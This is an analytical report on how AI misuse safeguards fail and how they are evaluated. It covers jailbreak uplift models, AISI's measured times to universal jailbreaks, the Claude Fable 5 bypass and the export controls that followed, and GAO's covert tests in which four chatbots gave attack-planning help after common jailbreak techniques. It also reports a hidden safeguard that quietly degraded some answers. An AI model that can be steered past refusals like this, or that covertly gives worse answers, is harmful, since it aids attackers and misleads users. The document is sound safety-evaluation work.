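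In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, risk passes the threshold three months after the universal jailbreak appears, so a one-month response is fast enough. They call the one-month figure arbitrary. It represents the time a developer needs to notice and fix a problem, and a jailbreak that circulates privately for two weeks would use up half of it. They recommend that developers practise their response before release.

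The developer has to act on a forecast. In the example, doubling the number of attempts raises the current uplift to only 6, which looks safe, but the developer should act at once because a sudden failure could now take the uplift past 25 in 19 days. The paper is inconsistent about when the month for action begins. Its outline counts from when the developer sees risk rising towards the threshold, while the full safety case counts from when risk is already above it, which would allow a month of unacceptable risk.

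Fixing a safeguard doesn't undo the help novices have already received. After a 30-day failure in the example, the uplift stays at 21.1 for another 170 days, until the attempts that spanned the whole failure have ended. If a second 30-day failure occurs during the same attempts, the uplift reaches 53.8, the same as after a single 60-day failure. A developer could therefore meet its one-month deadline every time and still exceed the threshold.

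Repeated failures are a realistic worry. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that research by one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. Developers who fix jailbreaks one by one may leave many others in place.

OpenAI follows parts of this approach. Its GPT-5.6 system card promises continuous automated red-teaming after release and describes a rapid response team. OpenAI also retested its later model, Astra, against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which helps prevent an update from reintroducing an old vulnerability. Neither measure commits the company to a deadline based on how quickly risk would grow.

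### What AISI's measurements imply

AISI regularly measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 report compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. By then, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

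When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the model's safeguards as the company's strongest to date. AISI developed a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests in six hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards but that AISI could not verify the final version.

AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix those that AISI had reported by launch, though AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. AISI's testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and how the classifiers labelled each request, which real attackers can't. An equally skilled outsider would therefore need more effort than the testers' times suggest.

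If a novice in the example could find a jailbreak in seven hours, roughly one working day, instead of six days, the uplift would rise from 3 to 15 and the time allowed for a response would fall from 34 days to 14. If it took ten minutes, the uplift would be 23.7, and a sudden failure would take it past the threshold in less than two days. Almost all the remaining protection would come from account bans.

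AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to find a jailbreak. But the safety case requires red-teamers who are more skilled than novices, so using the experts' times is a reasonable precaution. A novice may also be able to copy or buy a jailbreak instead of finding one.

Seven hours of work to find a jailbreak would hardly matter in a 200-day project if the attacker had to do it only once, but it becomes a serious obstacle when patches and bans repeatedly force the attacker to start again. AISI's figures measure the time to a first universal jailbreak, so a developer would still need to measure how long each jailbreak lasts.

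A developer can't assume that a result for one harm or product applies to another. AISI found that the same model could be much easier to jailbreak for requests outside biology. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* gives jailbreak times from 30 minutes to five hours for the latest models from different providers. AISI also found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (*R*² = 0.097). An upgrade can therefore raise *p*₁, the danger without safeguards, and leave *E*(*r*) unchanged.

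A red team that finds nothing has only set an upper limit on the risk. Anthropic's newer classifiers withstood 1,700 hours of red-teaming, but if discoveries come at random and at a constant rate, that result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with one universal jailbreak about every 570 hours. Automation could also make hours of human effort a poor measure of the risk. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

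Other published figures are even harder to use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the uplift model requires the time an attacker spends per fulfilled request, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

### A toy model and the threats nobody imagined

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, but think developers can choose conservative values. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, but advise caution when the conclusion depends heavily on the model's details.

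The uncertainty could easily be large enough to change the conclusion. If the experts' estimates of the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success are each three times too low, the true uplift is 27 times the estimate, which in the example means 81 deaths a year instead of 3. The developer can choose more pessimistic values, but the paper warns that excessive caution would be "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

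Better data would help more than refining the formula further. In a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world. In the example safety case, several crucial claims, including the claim that the test requests represent what malicious users would ask, are supported only by "expert assessment". To judge these claims, an outsider would need to know who the experts were and how much they disagreed.

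A more basic objection is that a safety case can cover only the threats that someone has imagined. The developer must first assert that only one route to harm matters, and the red team then tests that route. A flawless safety case about the misuse of AI for biological weapons would have remained valid throughout the surge of sexualised images on X, because it would not have covered images.

Carefully chosen test requests can cover more kinds of misuse than experts have listed. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless uses, such as certain malware tasks. If red-teamers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with other tasks in the same category, including ones nobody has thought of. Continued red-teaming can also uncover new jailbreaks. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a safety case as an ongoing process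 that developers may need to revise as new routes to harm emerge.

This reply works reasonably well for new methods of causing a known kind of harm, but much less well for kinds the developer never considered. Even if the developer of an image editor had thought of undressing requests, the argument from slow progress would not have helped, because one successful request is enough to harm someone. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm, and leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. For harms of this kind, a developer has to block nearly every such request from launch or keep the feature off the market until it can.

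## Claude Fable 5: a bypass found within three days of launch

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately blocked many requests that it thought were probably harmless. Anthropic said it preferred these false positives to missed attacks because the underlying model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Researchers at Amazon still found a way past the safeguards within three days. The US government responded with an export control order, and Anthropic took the model offline worldwide for almost three weeks while the two sides argued about how dangerous the bypass was.

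### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Anthropic released the same model, with identical weights, in two forms. Fable 5 went to the public with cybersecurity safeguards. Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted, went only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defending critical software. Only the safeguards therefore kept Fable 5's users from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities.

Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for the two models that breaking these safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but not to be perfectly robust. It also concluded that Fable 5 gave no more help with cyberattacks than Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model already public, because most flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 instead.

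These promises are unusually easy to test because they specify an attacker, a length of time and a baseline. But Anthropic did not define what it would mean for the safeguards to hold. Within a few hours, AISI's testers got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get a complete one. Whether the safeguards held therefore depends on whether they were meant to prevent all harmful answers or only complete attacks. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

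Anthropic also cited a bug bounty in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a figure that The Hacker News (2026) and SecurityWeek repeated. The system card shows that the participants mainly attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with similar safeguards. They made about 100,000 attempts on that model and found two jailbreaks, each for a single task. Fable 5 received only 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, which made their work harder than a real attacker's.

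Anthropic's automated attacker, which could rewind conversations, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, needed five days to adapt one jailbreak to the final safeguards. Both results suggest Fable 5 was much harder to break than its predecessors, though most of this evidence came from Anthropic or from testers it had chosen.

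### The safety margin and the fallback

Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers have the same two-stage design as Anthropic's newer constitutional classifiers. If they flag a request in one of Claude's apps, the system sends it to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Businesses that use the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up their own fallback.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company chose which requests to block. Anthropic blocks clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably harmless but close to ambiguous. It calls this last group the *safety margin*, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin catches harmful requests that look slightly safer than they are. It also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, which may only unlock requests within the margin, where the answers are probably harmless anyway.

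A fallback makes a wide margin less disruptive, since a wrongly flagged user still gets an answer from a fairly capable model. Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions used the fallback. As The Hacker News pointed out, this figure includes correct blocks, so it sets an upper limit on the disruption but does not measure the false-positive rate. It is also an average across all users. Anthropic blocked almost every biology question at launch, so biologists may have been sent to the fallback constantly.

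### A safeguard users could not see

One of Fable 5's original safeguards gave people worse answers without their knowledge. It applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would speed up rival developers who might not have comparable safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, describes the safeguard as modifying users' queries and steering the model's behaviour.

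Anthropic disclosed the policy in a paragraph of its 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the reaction was furious. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

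Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day of the launch. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company revised the system card on 11 June, and these requests now visibly fall back to an Opus model.

The hidden version was a worse safeguard as well as a less honest one. A user who got a poor answer could not tell whether a classifier had intervened or the model had made a mistake, so they could not report a false positive. Researchers comparing models might also have published misleading results. Outsiders learned about the policy only because Anthropic described it, and it would have been very hard to detect in the 0.03% of traffic it affected.

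### Amazon's report and the export control order

Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the bypass while stress-testing Fable 5 and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the bypass during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

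The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get government approval before offering Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. The law firm Steptoe explains that under the "deemed export" rule, giving a foreign national access inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered some of Anthropic's employees.

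Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., but Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available. A US official also confirmed the order's existence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Senior engineers from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

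### Whether the bypass was dangerous

The Amazon researchers disguised security work as ordinary software maintenance. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. In an interview with The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026), she said that Fable 5 refused a direct request to examine deliberately insecure code, but cooperated when the researchers reworded the request and did some further steps by hand. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

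Anthropic argued that this gave an attacker nothing new. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known.

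If those results are right, the answers Amazon obtained were not very dangerous. But the results do not show what else the same technique could have obtained. Fable 5 is especially dangerous because it can find flaws that weaker models cannot, and the comparison Anthropic described covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. A better test would apply the technique to much harder targets and compare Fable 5's results with Opus 4.8's. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-level models, but its account of the incident includes no results from such a test.

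The demonstration code is also harder to dismiss than the list of flaws. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its classifiers should block. Finding flaws that other models can find counts as low-risk, and Anthropic expects to allow much of it. Developing exploits counts as high-risk, with no exception for exploits that weaker models could write. By that standard, the classifiers appear to have missed code they should have blocked, even if it did little harm. Anthropic might reply that a short demonstration is not a usable weapon.

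Officials judged the bypass by the capabilities it might expose. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, pointed out that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a kind of cyberweapon. According to New Kerala (2026), he found it "difficult to fathom" how a jailbreak of such a system could be anything but serious. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats in the same way because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, it doesn't matter much that GPT-5.5 could give the same answers, because bypassing its safeguards would expose fewer dangerous capabilities.

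*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that officials also consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the NSA believed it was possible to remove Fable 5's guardrails, which would be far more serious than the narrow bypass Anthropic described. But the claim comes from unnamed people, and without the NSA's analysis, outsiders can't tell whether the agency had found a broader jailbreak or was describing the same one in stronger language.

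The bypass may not have been the government's only reason for the order, which also covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5 users already had access without the cybersecurity safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 hardly explains its inclusion. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was urging emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. Officials were reportedly unhappy that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 with access to an earlier Mythos model. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported suspicions that a Chinese-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but it was unclear what evidence the government had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised this with it.

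An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. People familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had also warned Bessent about other developers' models. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for feedback on the model.

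Most of the independent experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Moussouris, who said Anthropic was not paying her, agreed that the bypass was easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders need to ask. She and other security specialists, led by Alex Stamos, asked the government in an open letter to lift the controls.

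The letter is weaker evidence about the bypass. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues would stake their reputations on the controls being unjustified "whatever the paper says", which suggests that some of them had not read Amazon's report. Their argument was mainly about the model's value to defenders, which they are well qualified to judge. Outside the administration, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the order.

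The two sides also gave conflicting accounts of the days before the shutdown. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* report several of the claims in this table.

| Disputed point | Anthropic or people close to it | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to launch | The government explicitly approved the release | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway |
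| Warning | A call at 1 p.m. on 12 June gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat | They had spent hours that day asking Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| Response to the bypass | The technique was narrow, and other models could do the same | Chief executive Dario Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model |
| Evidence | The government offered only verbal evidence | The NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings |

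The officials were right that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen, because the system card had predicted one. Anthropic had promised a high level of resistance and a quick response, while some officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many security experts told Herrera and Nolan that no developer knows how to build such guardrails. If the government had applied that standard to every company, it would have had to withdraw every leading model.

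### The repair and what it cost users

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. No outside group has published a test confirming either claim. The figure also covers only one technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block the same kind of request disguised in a different way.

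Anthropic wrote that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), however, a US official said that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and that the company then made more. CAISI could have thought the safeguards strong overall and still wanted this gap closed, but only Anthropic reports its favourable verdict.

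The fix improved security less than the 99% figure suggests. Fable 5 now sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. An attacker can therefore still get almost the same help with the flaws in Amazon's report. The new classifier helps only if the technique could also have uncovered flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find, which the government feared and Anthropic denied.

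Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it did not publish the size of the increase. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that coding tasks had become more restricted and that Fable 5 would not answer basic biology questions. Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way and waste computing power. Her complaint is persuasive because the blocked technique resembled everyday defensive work, so a classifier that stops it will also stop some defenders.

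As part of the settlement, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. These promises do not specify how strong the safeguards must be.

Anthropic eased the restrictions on biology questions first. On 7 August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that, in the company's own tests, had cut the number of biology questions Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe the harmless uses it allows in much more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 can now answer more questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, but it still falls back to the weaker model for virology, toxicology and molecular design.

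Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "generally" still catch harmful and dual-use research but gave no miss rate, so the 85% fall in fallbacks can't be used to work out how many dangerous questions now get through. The size of the fall does show how broad the original block was. Anthropic defended the broad block by saying that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Starting with a broad block also protects against misuse nobody has thought of, since a developer who blocks nearly all biology does not need to list every dangerous question in advance.

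Cybersecurity has improved more slowly, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still tells users to expect high fallback rates for routine security tasks. The classifiers read files and search results as well as messages, so text the user did not write can trigger a block. Anthropic charges for some requests it blocks before giving any answer, to deter coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It limits these charges to biology, copying the model and frontier AI development, where it says false positives are rarest.

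In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1, a successor with stronger hacking abilities. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for it but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true if the classifier has become better at telling requests apart, and Anthropic counts only unintended blocks as false positives.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

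The score depends on four questions:

- *Capability gain*: how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
- *Breadth*: for how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- *Ease of weaponisation*: how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- *Discoverability*: how easily can an attacker learn the technique?

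Assessors add up the four scores and convert the total to a level. They may raise that level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, for example because the developer has no quick fix, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell then would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw.

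Amazon's bypass would score high on two of the four questions. It was easy to use, despite some manual steps, and press coverage has made it easy to discover. It also worked on more than one vulnerability, so its breadth was above zero. But if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct, the capability gain was zero and the bypass rates CJS-0. If the NSA was right that attackers could remove the guardrails, the capability gain could be large, and the other three scores would raise the level further.

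The scale usefully narrows the dispute to one measurement, but it doesn't settle who should make it. Anthropic scored its own model's jailbreak using tests it ran itself. An independent body could run the same tests, add the harder targets missing from Anthropic's comparison, and publish the results.

Measuring against other available models also means that the same jailbreak of Fable 5 will score lower as competitors release more capable models with weaker safeguards, even though attackers in general will be more dangerous. The score is a reasonable guide to how much one company's failure adds to the risk, but a poor guide to whether the total risk is acceptable, which the safety case in the previous section tried to establish with a fixed threshold.

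Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary protections immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It set no deadline for completing a fix. In late November 2026, its page still described the severity scale as an early draft. It is unclear whether Amazon, Microsoft or Google use the scale for their own models.

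Anthropic has begun to use similar language in its safety claims. In the system card for Fable 5.1, it reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" means the same thing as on the draft scale, that statement does not rule out jailbreaks rated CJS-3, which Anthropic would call high severity.

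## The US Government Accountability Office's covert tests of four chatbots

Much of the evidence in the dispute over Fable 5 came from Anthropic, from testers it had chosen, or from officials who did not publish their findings. By contrast, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government work for the US Congress, tested four chatbots earlier in 2026 without the companies' knowledge. Its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and asked for help planning attacks in the United States. Each chatbot gave them usable information in less than 12 hours.

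### How GAO ran the tests

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI. The audit lasted from December 2025 to October 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), and GAO did the testing in the spring. It released the results on 18 November in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

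MeriTalk (2026) reports that GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose four widely used American platforms. It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Random assignment prevented the investigators from matching a platform with the scenario they expected it to handle worst. But ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) points out that GAO tested each platform only once.

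The investigators used the consumer versions available at the time. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists these as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these names cover several models, so the list does not show exactly which safeguards the investigators faced.

GAO then checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts. A bomb squad commander confirmed that the explosive devices would detonate. GAO called the plans "largely viable", but it left out checks that would have been unsafe and did not claim that a real attack would succeed.

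The plans also contained mistakes, as some maps were inaccurate and some answers overlooked physical barriers. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that the two bomb plans were "free of hallucinations". That seems too generous, because IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one plan relied on a public event that was not scheduled for the date it gave, and that only the bomb plans gave exact dates.

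### Safeguards that triggered and still failed

The investigators triggered safeguards on all four platforms. According to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, both chatbots in the bomb scenario refused at first, and one in the grid scenario refused part of what the investigators wanted before providing it. GAO got past these refusals with common techniques. It has not published its prompts or revealed which platform produced which plan.

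The chatbots therefore identified at least some of the requests as dangerous. But each refusal blocked only that request, so the investigators could try again.

OpenAI's review of the tests shows that a low failure rate does little to stop someone who keeps trying. The company examined 325 responses and said three (0.9%) fell short of its policies. Walsh described what was presumably the same review, of more than 300 prompts, in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). He said the company had classed about a third of the results as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections to something safer. "We got the nefarious information that we were after," he said, "so in this case, those safeguards didn't work."

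Both descriptions can be accurate. If each request independently has a 0.9% chance of producing a bad answer, someone who makes 325 requests has about a 95% chance of getting at least one. To reduce that chance to 5%, OpenAI would need a failure rate of about 1 in 6,300.

OpenAI counted individual responses that broke its policies, whereas GAO judged the finished plan. Answers that look harmless separately can be useful together, so responses other than the three OpenAI counted may also have helped.

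### Why late action matters

One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed text from the investigators' chat histories. GAO could not determine whether these removals were safety measures or errors.

If a developer promises to *prevent* its chatbot from giving dangerous help, it has broken that promise once the user has read the answer, and deleting the text later does little good if the user has copied it. A developer that promises only to detect and punish misuse might count the late suspension as a success, even though the investigator already had the plan. To make its guarantee useful, a developer would therefore specify how quickly it will act, and would report accounts suspended before a harmful answer separately from those suspended afterwards.

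Late action still has some value, because carrying out a plan takes time. If a company detects the conversation a day later and alerts the police, the police may be able to prevent an attack. A suspension alone is much weaker. After OpenAI suspended the future Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, the attacker opened a second one.

### What the chatbots added to a web search

Anthropic's main objection was that GAO had no comparison group and therefore could not measure uplift. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

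That admission weakens GAO's claim that the chatbots produced in hours plans that "could have taken weeks or months". GAO acknowledged that the information was not new and that many of the details were available online. It had no comparison group that used only a search engine, so "weeks or months" is an untested estimate, though it may be right.

OpenAI objected that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators. The complaint is reasonable because the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. GAO pointed OpenAI to the description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had supplied information that someone could use in an attack.

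GAO could answer both objections by giving several teams the same scenario and the same amount of time, allowing only half of them to use a chatbot, and having experts score the plans without knowing which team wrote them.

Uplift matters more for estimating how much harm the chatbots might cause than for deciding whether a company kept its word. In its reply, OpenAI cited its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It says that models should refuse when the context suggests illicit intent, "even if the same information would be appropriate in another context". Under that rule, OpenAI can't excuse an answer merely because the information is online. It could argue that the investigators hid their intent, although the refusals suggest that ChatGPT sometimes detected it.

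### What the other companies said they had promised

Google said it expected users to follow its policy against using Gemini to enable dangerous activities. Like xAI's acceptable use policy, this policy applies to users and not to the model, so only the investigators violated it.

Anthropic said it designs its safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated" and therefore uses several layers. It accepted that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, and said it took the finding seriously. Anthropic's statement claims more for the combined layers than for any one of them. GAO's investigators used the ordinary product, so they were testing the combined layers, and they got past them.

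SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, replied that it moderates different kinds of account differently, and that the paid American accounts GAO used have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. Paying customers may well be less likely to misuse Grok on average, but a person planning an attack in the United States could easily have a paid American account. Any looser moderation for this group would therefore apply to the people GAO was imitating.

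### Older models and OpenAI's replay

All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the tests. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), said GAO had used "an older version of ChatGPT". GAO accepted that its results described one point in time. Developers now replace models so quickly that they could give the same response to almost any ten-month audit, unless the auditor retests newer versions.

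OpenAI sent the requests behind the 325 responses to GPT-6 Astra, its newer model, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives overall. Astra refused the requests that had led to the three bad responses. GAO did not verify these results.

Even if the results are accurate, a replay is an easier test than the original. GAO's investigators could change their approach when ChatGPT refused, whereas OpenAI sent Astra requests written for an older model. Three refusals out of three are also weak statistical evidence. Even if Astra failed on 63% of such requests, it would refuse three in a row about 5% of the time. A better test would give investigators another 12 hours with Astra and let them adapt their requests.

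### What four successes in four can show

GAO's result disproves any claim that these safeguards always prevent this kind of help, since even one success would have been enough. Estimating how often a similar attempt would succeed is much harder.

Suppose that every attempt like GAO's has the same chance of success, *p*, and that the four tests were independent. The chance of four successes is then *p*⁴. Setting this equal to 5% gives

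*p* = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

If the true success rate were below 47%, GAO would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding all four times. This makes 47% the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound, which falls quickly with fewer tests.

| Tests considered | Successes | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All four platforms | 4 of 4 | 47% |
| The two platforms given one scenario | 2 of 2 | 22% |
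| One platform | 1 of 1 | 5% |

The success rate probably differs between platforms, because they have different safeguards and faced different scenarios. But 47% is still a lower bound on the average of the four rates, because for any given average, four successes are most likely when all four rates are equal. An individual company's rate could be very different from the average. If three platforms' safeguards failed every time and the fourth's failed only 5% of the time, GAO would still have a 5% chance of succeeding on all four.

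The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. The same office ran all four tests, and its investigators could use what they learned on one platform against the next. The platforms may also share weaknesses. In the extreme case, if all four platforms always failed or held together, the tests would provide no more evidence than one, and the bound would fall to 5%.

GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare platforms. Even a precise success rate would apply only to attempts like GAO's. The investigators posed as ordinary users, but they worked for an office that audits cybersecurity and had no reason to fear the police. They may have been more skilled and more persistent than most people who would ask for such help. GAO also noted that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

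Other outside tests do compare platforms. Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* describes a study in which only Claude consistently tried to discourage violence, while Meta AI, Snapchat's My AI and Replika provided no meaningful prevention. But GAO still obtained attack information from Claude, so a chatbot that usually discourages violence may still provide such information to someone deliberately trying to bypass its safeguards.

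### Covert tests and arranged tests

Developers know about most government tests of their models and help arrange them. CAISI, the US government's main centre for testing AI models, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards so that it can look for national security risks. These tests can reveal dangerous abilities before a model's release, which a covert test of a finished product can't do, but they don't show whether the public version's safeguards work.

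Other arranged tests examine the safeguards themselves. teiss reports that Anthropic gave CAISI detailed documentation of its safety mechanisms and known weaknesses, and patched the flaws CAISI found. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that government researchers also found previously unknown weaknesses in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Inside knowledge helps testers find such flaws and developers fix them quickly.

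Testers have found failures even when developers cooperated. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave "answers that should have been prevented" when the American and British institutes tested it before its release in 2024. GAO showed again that people can bypass a chatbot's safeguards, but its more useful contribution was to test the whole service that customers use, including the systems meant to detect suspicious accounts.

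GAO's earlier report, *Generative AI Training, Development, and Deployment Considerations*, recorded developers' statements that they monitor how people use their models. One developer said it restricted users who broke its rules. A test arranged with the developer may not show whether this works, because the developer may know which accounts belong to the testers and leave them open. In the covert tests, GAO could see how the companies responded to customers they didn't know were testers, and the only suspension came too late.

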